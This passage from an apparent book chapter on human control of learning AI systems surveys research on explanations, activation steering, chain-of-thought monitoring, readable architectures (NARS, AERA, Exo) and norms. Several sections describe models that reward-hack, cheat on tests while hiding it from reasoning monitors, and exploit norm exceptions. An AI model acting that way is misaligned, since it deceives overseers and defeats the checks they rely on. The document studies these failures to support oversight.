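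In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings each were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice, and the researchers selected the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The other groups also saw a written explanation, separate assessments based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both.

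Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they did not help people spot errors. Rejection of wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The separate assessments raised acceptance of correct advice by about as much, but more clearly reduced rejection of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. People treated agreement between the two assessments as a sign that the advice was right, although the advice was right just as often when the assessments disagreed.

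| | Advice only | Advice, explanations and separate assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions overall | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The fuller display led to more correct decisions only because the advice was usually right. If the advice is right with probability a, the share of correct decisions is

a × (share of correct advice accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

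If the AI got worse and people kept behaving the same way, the fuller display would lose its advantage once the advice was right less than about 47% of the time. If the advice was right 25% of the time, people with the fuller display would make 45.9% of their decisions correctly, while people who saw only the advice would get 49.8% right. The fuller display would therefore lead to worse decisions when a system had gone badly wrong, which is when control matters most. Even in the actual experiment, a person who accepted all the advice without reading anything would have scored 75%, well above the average of any group.

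One experiment on car prices is limited evidence, but Mishra and colleagues cite others with similar results. In some, explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it was correct. A meta-analysis found that AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that an AI was unreliable. It also reports that people are more likely to question a decision when its visual and written explanations conflict, whereas in the car experiment visible disagreement changed nothing. These results may differ because people can check some explanations but not others. Mishra and colleagues point to research suggesting that reliance depends on whether a person can verify a claim independently. For example,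 an air traffic controller can test "heavy aircraft ahead" by looking up the aircraft's type in a second, but "unusual traffic pattern" gives her nothing to test.

Another remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes advice take more effort to accept. It reduces over-reliance, but the extra effort would be hard to make at a busy arrivals desk.

### What people do with an explanation

A person can fully understand an explanation and still have no way to act on it. For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers, showing them mock-ups of systems that recommended drug doses or course placements. They catalogued 12 kinds of information that the participants wanted and 60 actions the participants would take with it.

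Most of the actions the researchers counted were mental (2,190), such as trusting the system more or thinking of another treatment. Another 270 took place in the outside world, such as calling a pharmacist, and only 200 used the system itself. When asked what they would do with information about the model's variables, one doctor could only think of trusting the application more. A change of mind may still lead to an intervention later. The mock-ups didn't respond to input, so the counts reflect what people expected to do.

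Information about how to report a problem or get help prompted the most actions in the outside world. A teacher said that waiting a semester for a correction would destroy any faith in the system, and a doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. The feedback part of the loop therefore needs somebody who can fix the fault in time, however good the explanation is.

### Steering a model from the inside

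Engineers have a more direct option than a user does. If they know which feature inside a network stands for an airline, they can try to turn that feature down. This is called steering. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe in *Steering LLMs?*, a sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features, the engineer sets one feature to a chosen value, and the network continues from the altered activations. Because the method restores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, it amounts to

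x′ = x + (α − z)d

Here x is the list of activations, d is the pattern of activations that represents the feature, z is how active the feature is now, and α is the value the engineer wants. Suppose x is (1, 1), and the airline feature has the pattern (0.6, 0.8) and an activity of 1. Setting the activity to 0 changes the activations to (0.4, 0.2), and the later layers compute the landing order from these new values. Setting it to 3 would give (2.2, 2.6) and exaggerate the airline's influence.

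*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways of changing a model. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers tried to make two small Gemma models include it in answers to unrelated requests. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. The researchers also used AUROC to measure how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text.

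| Method | Detecting the concept (guessing = 0.5) | Changing the answer (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods for finding a concept inside the network but among the worst for changing what the network wrote. A pattern can reliably accompany a concept without being a good way to control it. With every method, stronger steering also made the network worse at following the request.

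Jørgensen and Hansen think these results understate how well sparse autoencoders work, partly because the features had poor labels. They relabelled the features by matching them with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several of the sites, steering then did about as well as LoRA had in the earlier tests. It was almost as good as prompting at getting the topic into the answer, but its overall score was still lower. They describe steering as controlled "damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

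Both comparisons used small models from 2024 and mostly simple topics, and prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow instructions. Still, the method that did best requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Wu and colleagues do cite an earlier study, though, that found features especially good at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in its code. Internal access may matter more during training than afterwards, since blocking a single pattern of activations during fine-tuning has prevented broad misbehaviour.

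Steering is perhaps most useful for testing explanations. If an engineer turns down the "airline" feature and the delays disappear, she has much better evidence that the label is right than if she had only seen that the feature was active when the delays appeared.

### What happens when training punishes bad thoughts

Written reasoning is the easiest explanation for people to use, because anyone can read it, and another AI can read large amounts of it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested whether a monitor could detect behaviour such as cheating or bias in 24 environments. In almost every environment, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. A developer could therefore use a smaller model that reasons for longer, which would need more computing but have similar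 ability and be easier to monitor.

A developer who can see a model planning to cheat will be tempted to train the plan away. Baker and colleagues studied this in 2025. As *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports, penalising bad reasoning during reinforcement learning led to cheating behind harmless-looking text. An invented example shows why. Suppose cheating earns 10 points, honest work earns 4 on average, and the monitor deducts 10 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

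| What the model does | Points for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Works honestly | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With the penalty, honest work scores higher than open cheating, but silent cheating scores highest. If training leads the model to silent cheating (the third row), the model still cheats but no longer leaves the evidence that would reveal it.

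This is a serious problem for the closed loop, because people's feedback can make the explanations they base it on less reliable. If engineers at the arrivals desk penalised every explanation that mentioned an airline, the system could learn to cite wake spacing instead and keep delaying the same flights. Korbak, Carroll and Baker, writing for OpenAI in 2026, restate the company's commitment not to apply such pressure directly to the reasoning of its leading models.

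Keeping that commitment has proved difficult. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI discovered that some AI graders used in training could see the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of training attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models. OpenAI found no measurable loss of monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly accepts its analysis.

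But the tests could have missed a rare effect. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and gets a lower grade each time. Over a very large training run, the model might learn to omit such remarks without any change in its general monitorability score. The review puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%.

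### Reasoning can become uninformative without any penalty

A model's reasoning may become misleading even when training doesn't reward or penalise the reasoning itself. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions but depended only on the final output. The first task set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The second was to compare two equally good responses, but the reward favoured choosing the one from Gemini. The third was to write correct code, but the reward went to code that passed only some of the tests.

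The models learned the rewarded behaviour, but their reasoning was still mostly about the instructions in the prompts. Some wrote answers three times over the word limit after reasoning about how to stay within it. A monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model exploited the flawed reward.

OpenAI's 2025 study found no material loss of monitorability during two of its large training runs. Yan and Hewitt's result may differ because they chose rewards that consistently opposed the instructions, whereas a commercial training run contains many tasks whose rewards are mostly sound. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what a bad reward can do than of how often bad rewards have that effect in practice.

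Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the exploitation visible, though somebody still has to fix the reward. They had a language model study attempts that had earned different rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then put this description in the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model's reasoning now included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution".

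Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried to repair reasoning that had already become misleading. Their method rewards reasoning for making the model's own output easier to predict. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

r = log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)

where p(o | x, z) is the probability of output o after prompt x and reasoning z, and p̄ is the average probability of that output over several samples of reasoning for the same prompt. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the only other sample, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the reasoning is so bland that the output is equally likely after either sample, the reward is zero. No monitor takes part in this training, so the model gets no practice at evading one.

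The researchers applied this to a model they had trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor. At first, the model cheated in 86.3% of its answers, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the repair, the model cheated in 26.6% of its answers, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheats, with few extra false alarms. The share of all answers that contained an undetected cheat fell from about 85% to 17%, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats.

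### Which explanations help with which kind of control

When people set a system's goal, the most useful explanation shows what the training actually rewards. An engineer who reads that a model needs to produce buggy code can tell that the reward is wrong before the model reaches users. People don't need such an explanation to state the goal, since a plain instruction outperformed every method of steering a model by changing its internals.

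Where a solution criterion exists, such as the spacing test for landing orders, a person can check a single result without being given a reason for it. Otherwise, she needs a reason she can test independently of the system. A fluent reason that she cannot test may only make her more willing to agree.

Explanations matter most for correction, because people must find the cause of a fault to remove it reliably. The explanation must have passed a counterfactual test, but it does not have to describe the inside of the network. Once such a test shows that the airline's name causes the delays, engineers can remove the name from the input and run the flights again. They should judge the repair by the delays rather than the stated reasons, because the system could have learned to give different reasons while still causing the same delays.

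People can learn from a model's written reasoning that they need to stop a system, unless training has taught the model to leave out the warning signs. They do not need an explanation to stop it. *Human-controllable AI* recommends that surgical robots have a highly visible pause button that overrides anything the robot is doing. A surgeon who sees the arm move the wrong way can press the button without knowing why it happened. She would need to know why before letting the robot continue, because pausing it would not fix the fault.

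## Designs meant to provide all three

A paused system is easier to correct if people can read what it has learned. NARS, AERA and a task-based approach from Novosibirsk make this possible by storing knowledge as statements, small models and rules instead of weights. Exo uses a large language model but never changes its weights, so everything new it learns is stored as text or code.

### NARS and its revisable beliefs

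NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, is the work of Pei Wang at Temple University and his collaborators. It assumes that a system never has enough knowledge, time or memory, and so it holds nothing as permanently certain. Its knowledge consists of short statements, or beliefs, in a formal language called Narsese. Each belief carries two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺ / w

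c = w / (w + 1)

Here w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the statement. Getting 5 heads in 10 coin tosses and getting 50 heads in 100 both give a frequency of 0.5 for "this coin lands heads". The confidence is 0.91 in the first case and 0.99 in the second, because more evidence makes the frequency harder to change.

*DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) shows a short inference from a working version. The user enters two statements, that a robin is a kind of bird and that a bird is a kind of animal, each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. When the user asks whether a robin is an animal, the program returns frequency 1 and confidence 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Confidence falls because the conclusion depends on two uncertain statements. The answer includes a stamp that lists the two inputs used, so a person can trace the inference. Bieger and Thórisson warn that traces of longer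 reasoning can become too large for anyone to follow.

NARS can also learn rules by observation. In another of Brady's examples, the program twice received the sequence "see food, grab, have food". When it next saw food and had the goal of having food, it grabbed, although nobody had given it a rule.

*Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (Hammer, 2022) compared this kind of learning with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. In Space Invaders, 86% of NARS's shots hit, against 85% for Q-learning. In Pong, NARS returned 80% of balls and Q-learning 61%, mainly because Q-learning never mastered the command that stops the bat. Without that command, both did almost perfectly. The tests were modest, since both programs received ready-made descriptions such as "ball left" instead of the picture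 on the screen, and table-based Q-learning dates from 1989.

People control NARS largely through the goals they give it, but even a goal they can read may lead to behaviour they don't want. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a button that usually hurts whoever presses it while a light is on, although 90% of presses overall cause no hurt. Programmers usually write "avoid hurt" as a goal to bring about "no hurt". Since pressing is usually followed by no hurt, NARS can infer that it should press the button, and may do so even when the light is on. Xu adds a separate kind of statement, the anti-goal, for events to avoid. NARS then treats anything likely to cause such an event as something to avoid too. So far Xu has checked the new rules on four very small cases.

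### AERA and its small causal models

AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, starts from a "seed", a small amount of code that its designers write. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how it then builds models of itself and its surroundings from experience and discards those that perform badly. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), each model has a left-hand pattern, a right-hand pattern and guard equations. A model for the arrivals desk might look like this:

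| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Left-hand pattern | Aircraft B follows aircraft A with a gap of g miles, at speeds v_B and v_A |
| Right-hand pattern | After t minutes the gap is g′ |
| Guard equation | g′ = g + (v_A − v_B) × t |

Suppose B is 5 nautical miles behind A, with A flying at 150 knots (2.5 miles a minute) and B at 180 knots (3 miles a minute). Reading the model from left to right gives a predicted gap of 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 miles after four minutes. Reading it from right to left turns the goal of keeping the gap at 5 miles into the subgoal of slowing B to 150 knots. AERA chains many such models together, and the chain also serves as an explanation of why B was told to slow down.

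Nivel and colleagues report that a prototype learned to hold real-time dialogue with people by observing such dialogue. The task is harder than Pong, but this is a single demonstration. Bieger and Thórisson also found AERA much less well documented than NARS.

AERA gives operators limited control, even though they can read its models. Its designers wanted it to run for long periods without operators. An operator can only give "indirect instruction", which AERA evaluates against its existing knowledge, much as a person would. The designers set firm limits by preventing AERA from rewriting some parts of itself. These include the part that manages its motivations, because AERA might otherwise remove its own constraints. An air traffic controller who needed to override a landing order immediately would have to use other software.

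### Tasks that come with a test

*Task Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Goncharov, Sviridenko and Vityaev in Novosibirsk, starts from the question of what a task is. They argue that a task is not defined until it has a solution criterion, because without one any answer would do. The criterion does not have to specify how to find a solution, just as thirsty people can tell when their thirst has gone without knowing in advance where to find water. A full definition also includes a model of the subject, the question, and the context, which covers what to do if the answer is negative.

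Mathematically, a task is a logical formula with blanks, and a solution is anything that fills the blanks and makes the formula true. At the arrivals desk, the blank could be a landing order L:

L contains each waiting aircraft exactly once, and every aircraft in L except the last has a gap of at least 3 miles behind it.

To keep checking fast, Goncharov and colleagues recommend a language restricted to Δ₀ formulas, in which "for every" and "there exists" may range only over the members of a given list. The formula above is Δ₀, and with 20 aircraft its spacing test takes 19 comparisons. Checking whether any possible order works could mean going through all 20! orders, about 2.4 billion billion. For Δ₀ formulas, a theorem guarantees under certain conditions that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Finding a good order can still be slow, because the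 theorem covers only checking a proposed one.

Nechesov, Vityaev and colleagues (2025), in *The Task-Based Approach*, describe how such a system learns. It looks for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then G", with conditions in terms that people in the field already use. A rule counts as a probabilistic law only if its probability is strictly higher than that of every rule made by dropping one or more of its conditions. Take 200 invented arrivals, where G means that the crew slows down early:

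| Conditions | Flights | Slowed early | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Route R | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Gusty wind | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Route R and gusty wind | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Route R, gusty wind and Tuesday | 5 | 4 | 80% |

"Route R and gusty wind" is a law, because 80% is higher than 50%, 30% and 20%. Adding the irrelevant condition "Tuesday" doesn't raise the share, so the longer rule is not a law. If all five Tuesday crews had slowed early, the share would have been 100% and the longer rule would have looked like a law, probably by luck. The definition concerns true probabilities, so anyone who applies it to a small sample also needs a statistical test.

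### What the Novosibirsk theorems establish

Laws can contradict each other. One may predict from a crew's route that it will slow early, while another predicts from its airline that it won't. Nechesov and colleagues deal with this by using only maximally specific laws, whose probability stays the same no matter what other true condition one adds. They cite a proof that predictions from such laws never contradict one another. They also cite a proof that their programming language can express every algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

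The paper then makes the much wider claims that explicit criteria eliminate the conditions for hallucination, the confident production of false statements, and that the group's software has had an impact in more than 12 industries. It gives no measurements for either claim, and neither follows from the theorems. Perfectly consistent predictions can still be wrong, for example when the rules come from last year's traffic. A solution criterion compares an answer with a model of the airport, which may omit a closed runway. A task can also use neural networks as "oracles", and no theorem guarantees that their outputs are correct.

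The paper's opening example is also poor evidence that the models were hallucinating. When asked for the sum 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, language models answer that it grows without limit, but when told to use Ramanujan summation, they answer −1. Nechesov and colleagues call this a stark contradiction, but the second request specifies a different method, and the method they describe does give −1. The example is a good argument for stating questions precisely.

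In a later paper from the group, *Is Task-Based AI the Missing Link Between Human and Machine Reasoning?* (Goncharov, Vityaev and colleagues, 2026), an explanation is a proof that the answer satisfies each criterion. In this design, language models work towards the goal while logic-based agents enforce the constraints.

### Exo and its editable code

Exo has two layers. The editable one starts at about 1,000 lines and holds the agent's instructions, its tools and the procedure that selects the language model's input. The protected one, about 20,000 lines, keeps the history and earlier versions, and contains a "guardian" that controls whether an edit takes effect.

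Krentsel and colleagues ran Exo in the online game RuneScape, where it wrote itself a tool for fighting monsters. After the tool repeatedly failed to attack a target, Exo revised it to skip targets that were stuck. A developer can read the revision and the failures that led to it, but the code does not show why the language model chose this fix over another, since that choice came from its weights.

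The benefit so far is mostly lower cost. On AppWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, Exo practised on 50 tasks with feedback and then did 100 new variants without feedback. It passed 96.9% of them, the same as the agent without the ability to edit itself, but the cost per task fell from 36 cents to 14. Exo cost more than two rival agents on work that rarely repeated, such as the game's quests, because it seldom reused the tools it built. With a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, it made few edits and did not reuse its new tools on the later tasks.

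Exo also produced different tools in three AppWorld runs with the same tasks in the same order. In two runs it built general tools, and in the third it built many that suited only one scenario. A developer who reviews one copy of Exo therefore can't assume that another copy has learned the same thing.

Developers can restore the code, the stored data and the working environment separately without losing the history. This depends on keeping the agent out of the protected layer, and Krentsel and colleagues note that their more permissive development setup does not enforce that. Someone outside the agent must also be able to stop it if it hangs.

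### One rule change in five systems

Suppose a directive raises the minimum gap between aircraft from 3 nautical miles to 5. Nobody seems to have tested this change on all of these designs, so the comparison below is based on how each one works.

In NARS, the speed of the change depends on how much weight the directive gets. Suppose the belief "a 3-mile gap is allowed" has 99 units of supporting evidence and none against. If staff enter the opposite at the default confidence of 0.9, it counts as only 9 units, since 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. NARS adds up the evidence, so the frequency becomes 99/108, or 0.92, and the system would still treat 3 miles as allowed. At a confidence of 0.999, the directive counts as 999 units, the frequency falls to 99/1,098, or 0.09, and the change is immediate. Re-entering the old rule at 0.999 would then raise the frequency only to 1,098/2,097, or 0.52, which is close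 to undecided. Restoring a saved copy of the memory would be a cleaner way to reverse the change. Staff could also enter the new rule with a date, because dated statements lose confidence over time, but the rule would then fade unless somebody renewed it.

The change can also spread to other beliefs. Temple University's course notes *Artificial General Intelligence* show a run in which NARS learns that a is b and that b is c, then receives strong evidence that a is not c. The frequency of "a is b" drops from 1 to 0.86 and that of "b is c" from 1 to 0.47. This is often sensible, because a false conclusion casts doubt on its premises. But suppose NARS had inferred the 3-mile rule from "this approach has precise radar" and "approaches with precise radar allow 3 miles". A directive issued because of wake turbulence would then also weaken NARS's beliefs about the radar.

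Only the goal changes; AERA's model of the gap still holds because the speeds and distances behave as before. Under the old minimum, aircraft B could keep flying at 180 knots for four minutes. Now it must slow to 150, and anyone can read the reason in the model. If designers change the goal, the change takes effect at once. If a controller only tells AERA about the directive, AERA weighs it against its existing knowledge and may not comply immediately. Any models AERA built by watching controllers work to a 3-mile minimum will also predict wrongly until they have failed often enough to be removed.

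In the task-based approach, staff change the minimum gap in the criterion from 3 miles to 5. The next landing order must pass the new test, and if it fails, the system can identify the two aircraft that are too close. Staff can undo the change by restoring the 3. But laws learned from traffic under the old minimum may no longer hold, and the task may have no solution. Aircraft at 150 knots can land 50 times an hour with 3-mile gaps but only 30 times an hour with 5-mile gaps. If 40 are due in an hour, no landing order can meet the criterion, and the context that Goncharov and colleagues require must specify what to do, such as holding some flights further out.

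Exo could edit its spacing tool within minutes of reading the directive. But the old figure may also appear elsewhere, perhaps in a saved instruction about when to turn an aircraft. The default guardian would still accept the edit, because it only checks that the code builds. Rollback restores the old tool but can't undo an instruction that a pilot has already followed.

A network whose weights encode the 3-mile minimum is the slowest to change. Recordings of past traffic all show the old spacing, so engineers first have to produce examples of the new one, then retrain and retest the network. Retraining may also change other behaviour, including the network's refusals. Restoring the old weights is simple but discards everything learned since. Engineers can avoid much of this by making the minimum one of the network's inputs, if they know beforehand which rules are likely to change.

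| Design | How fast the new minimum applies | Explaining the next decision | What else may change | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARS | At once, if the directive gets enough weight | A trace back to the inputs, possibly very long | Beliefs behind the old rule | Restore the memory; counter-evidence works poorly |
| AERA | At once through the goal, perhaps later through instruction | The chain of models and goals | Habits learned under the old rule may mislead | Reset the goal |
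| Task-based | At once | The test that an order passed or failed | Learned laws may be out of date; there may be no solution | Restore the old number |
| Exo | Minutes | Readable code, but an opaque model choosing how to use it | Copies of the old figure may conflict | Restore the earlier code |
| Retrained network | Probably days or longer | Needs a separate method, which engineers must retest | Possibly anything | Restore the old weights |

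Readable designs have a larger advantage with patterns that nobody announces. When a task-based system learns that crews on route R slow early in gusty wind, a controller can read the law and object that the real cause is a new speed limit on that route. If a network learned the same pattern, she would have no readable law to object to. But the task-based system could learn that law only because someone had already given it the terms "route" and "gusty wind".

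### Whether readable designs are capable enough

That dependence on ready-made terms is a major reason many researchers doubt these designs. Large networks learn their own ways to represent pictures, speech and text, while NARS had to receive "ball left" from another program. None of the demonstrations of NARS or AERA comes near what leading language models now do, such as working out the rules of unfamiliar games or proving famous conjectures. Sukhobokov, Belousov and colleagues (2024), in *A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI*, reviewed 42 designs aimed at AGI, including NARS and a task-based one, and found none with more than 60% of the functions they consider necessary. Their list includes consciousness and the management of emotions, so the percentage partly reflects their own idea of AGI.

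Supporters can answer that the two approaches can be combined, with a neural network handling perception and language and a readable system doing the reasoning. Hammer's own work with robots used a neural network to recognise objects. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) proposes using a language model to translate an English problem into a Narsese program, which NARS then runs. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and the question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. No rule connects these facts to innovation, so the program returns "uncertain" instead of a guess.

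Their results do not yet show that the combination works. They kept only problems that NARS answered correctly, so their collection of 1,000 can't be used to measure how often NARS fails. The small language model they trained only chooses between "true", "false" and "uncertain", and doesn't write programs. The translation can also change the meaning, because their converter turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C". An instruction to slow an aircraft or turn it when the gap closes would become an instruction to do both. NARS would then reason correctly from the wrong rules, and its trace would not show the translation error.

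Better evidence for hybrids comes from outside these four designs. Claude, an opaque network, wrote proofs about software libraries, and a small program that people can understand checked every step. This pairing already works at the limit of what AI can do, a level no purely readable design has reached. It works because mathematics has an exact test for a correct solution, and the checker itself learns nothing.

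At the arrivals desk, a hybrid could let a network propose landing orders, keep the 5-mile test in a fixed program, and store what it learns about crews as readable rules. The test would reject every order with too small a gap. But on a busy afternoon thousands of orders might pass, and the network would choose among them by a process nobody can read. It could put the same airline last every time without failing the test. Staff could add a criterion that limits each airline's share of the delay, but only after someone thought to look for the pattern.

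## What human norms and law demand of a learning system

Before the staff at the arrivals desk can limit each airline's share of the delay, they have to decide what share is fair. They could spread the delay evenly over all flights, or they could minimize the passengers' total waiting time. Moving a ten-minute delay from an aircraft with 300 people on board to one with 50 saves 2,500 passenger-minutes, but if staff do this all day, airlines with small aircraft get most of the delay. Both policies rest on respectable norms, and testing the software can't determine which one is right.

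### Norms that conflict, differ and change

Even written laws can conflict. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, describe a self-driving car that has an emergency vehicle behind it and a solid line beside it. One rule forbids crossing the line, and another requires the car to make way. They make the car's preferences depend on the legal context, so that staying in lane ranks highest in ordinary traffic and moving over ranks highest when an emergency vehicle needs to pass. This settles conflicts that designers have foreseen, but it helps less when there is also a cyclist on the other side of the line and nobody has ranked the outcomes for that case.

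Norms also differ between societies. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions worldwide on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia than elsewhere. *Human-controllable AI* argues that a car's ethical priorities should therefore come from agreement in society, not from its programmers. This does not settle which society's agreement applies when a car crosses a border.

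Norms also change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. An image generator without adequate safeguards could become illegal under the EU's AI law on that date without any change to its weights.

A fixed system therefore stops matching the norms of the people around it. Letting the system revise its norms as it learns can correct this, but its overseers may then lose track of what those norms are. Suppose the arrivals system learns that controllers let small infringements of the spacing minimum pass on busy afternoons, and it lowers its own standard to match. It has wrongly inferred from the controllers' behaviour that the requirement has changed. If the authorities had relaxed the minimum, the same revision would have been correct, so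 an overseer who sees only the tighter spacing can't tell whether the revision was justified.

### Rules, conduct and reasons

How serious this problem is depends on how the system represents its norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) distinguishes two main approaches. In one, designers write norms as explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and a program works out what follows from them. In the other, the system learns acceptable conduct from large amounts of data, or by trial and error with penalties for violations.

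Written rules are easy to read, and staff can change one in a minute, but they work badly in situations that nobody described or where every available action breaks some rule. A system that learns from conduct can pick up norms that nobody has managed to write down, such as the good workmanship that the Bluebird controllers expected. However, nobody can be sure what the system has learned. It may have absorbed the controllers' bad habits along with their good ones, or it may break the wrong norm when two conflict.

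A third approach gives the system reasons. A reason counts in favour of an action but can lose to a stronger one. Suppose the arrivals system has three:

1. A flight that has waited longest should land first.
2. A flight with a sick passenger should land first. This outranks reason 1.
3. No flight may move forward if that leaves too small a gap. This outranks both.

If flight X has waited longest and flight Y has a sick passenger, Y lands first. If the pilot of Y then reports that the passenger has recovered, the medical reason no longer applies and X goes first again. Nobody has to rewrite a rule or list this case as an exception. A controller who disagrees with a result can see which reason prevailed, and can add a reason or change how the reasons are ranked.

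GRACE, a method by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), builds an agent around such reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also worked on GRACE, summarises its three parts. A moral module uses the reasons to work out which kinds of action are permissible, a decision-making module looks for the most effective action among those, and a guard enforces the limits while the agent runs. This separation matters for a learning system because the part that learns to be efficient cannot change the norms.

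It does not remove the need for judgement, because the system still has to notice that a reason applies. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that language models do well on tidy ethical puzzles but struggle to pick out the morally relevant facts when these are buried in other material. If the system misses the pilot's remark about the sick passenger, it will choose the wrong landing order even if its reasoning is faultless.

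An agent can also exploit exceptions to a norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way nobody intended. Suppose flights low on fuel may land ahead of others, and the arrivals system gains from landing a certain flight early. The system could hold that flight until its fuel runs low, then apply the exception without breaking any rule about landing order. Alcaraz's design, π-NoCCHIO, pairs a learning agent with advisers that argue about whether a norm applies in a given situation. His thesis treats norm avoidance as a separate problem that needs its own countermeasures.

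### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define what would keep people in control of such a system when nobody supervises each action. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. It then became a central theme of United Nations talks. Diplomats could agree on the phrase partly because it was vague, but critics, including the United States, objected to its vagueness.

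Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a more definite meaning. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for what they do when they act through a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Applied to a machine, this gives two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that if the reasons were different, the behaviour would be too.
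- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system directly, so an arrivals system that runs unattended all night could satisfy both. Giving a controller formal authority over every landing order might satisfy neither condition if she approves the orders without understanding them.

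The definition does not specify which reasons the system must track. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons close to an action, such as a driver's reason to brake now, from distant ones, such as her plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A car can respond perfectly to the first kind and still fail to respond to the second. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for a professor who heads a research group. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the people the secretary has turned away are students, whom the professor has a duty to supervise.

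Continued learning can weaken a system's tracking of reasons, because the system can start responding to something that merely accompanies a reason. The customer-service agent that began granting refunds because they earned high ratings may once have tracked the reasons for a refund, but it ended up tracking the ratings. Tracking concerns what a system would do if the reasons changed, so a counterfactual test can check it, but only for the version tested. Tracking of distant reasons is hard to test because a failure shows up over a week of decisions rather than in any single one.

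Tracing is even harder to achieve. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can't predict what the machines will learn and so can't fairly be blamed for it. At the arrivals desk, the engineer understands how the system learns but doesn't know this airport's traffic, while the controller knows the traffic but not what the system has learned from it. By June, perhaps no single person will understand what the system can do.

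I don't think the responsibility gap is as wide as Matthias feared. The person who decided to let the system keep learning could have limited what it learned, tested it more often, or switched learning off. She may not be able to foresee a particular fault, but she can foresee that there will be faults. This holds only if she had those options and the time to use them, so the system must be designed to provide both, and she must use them.

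### Deciding in advance what the agent should care about

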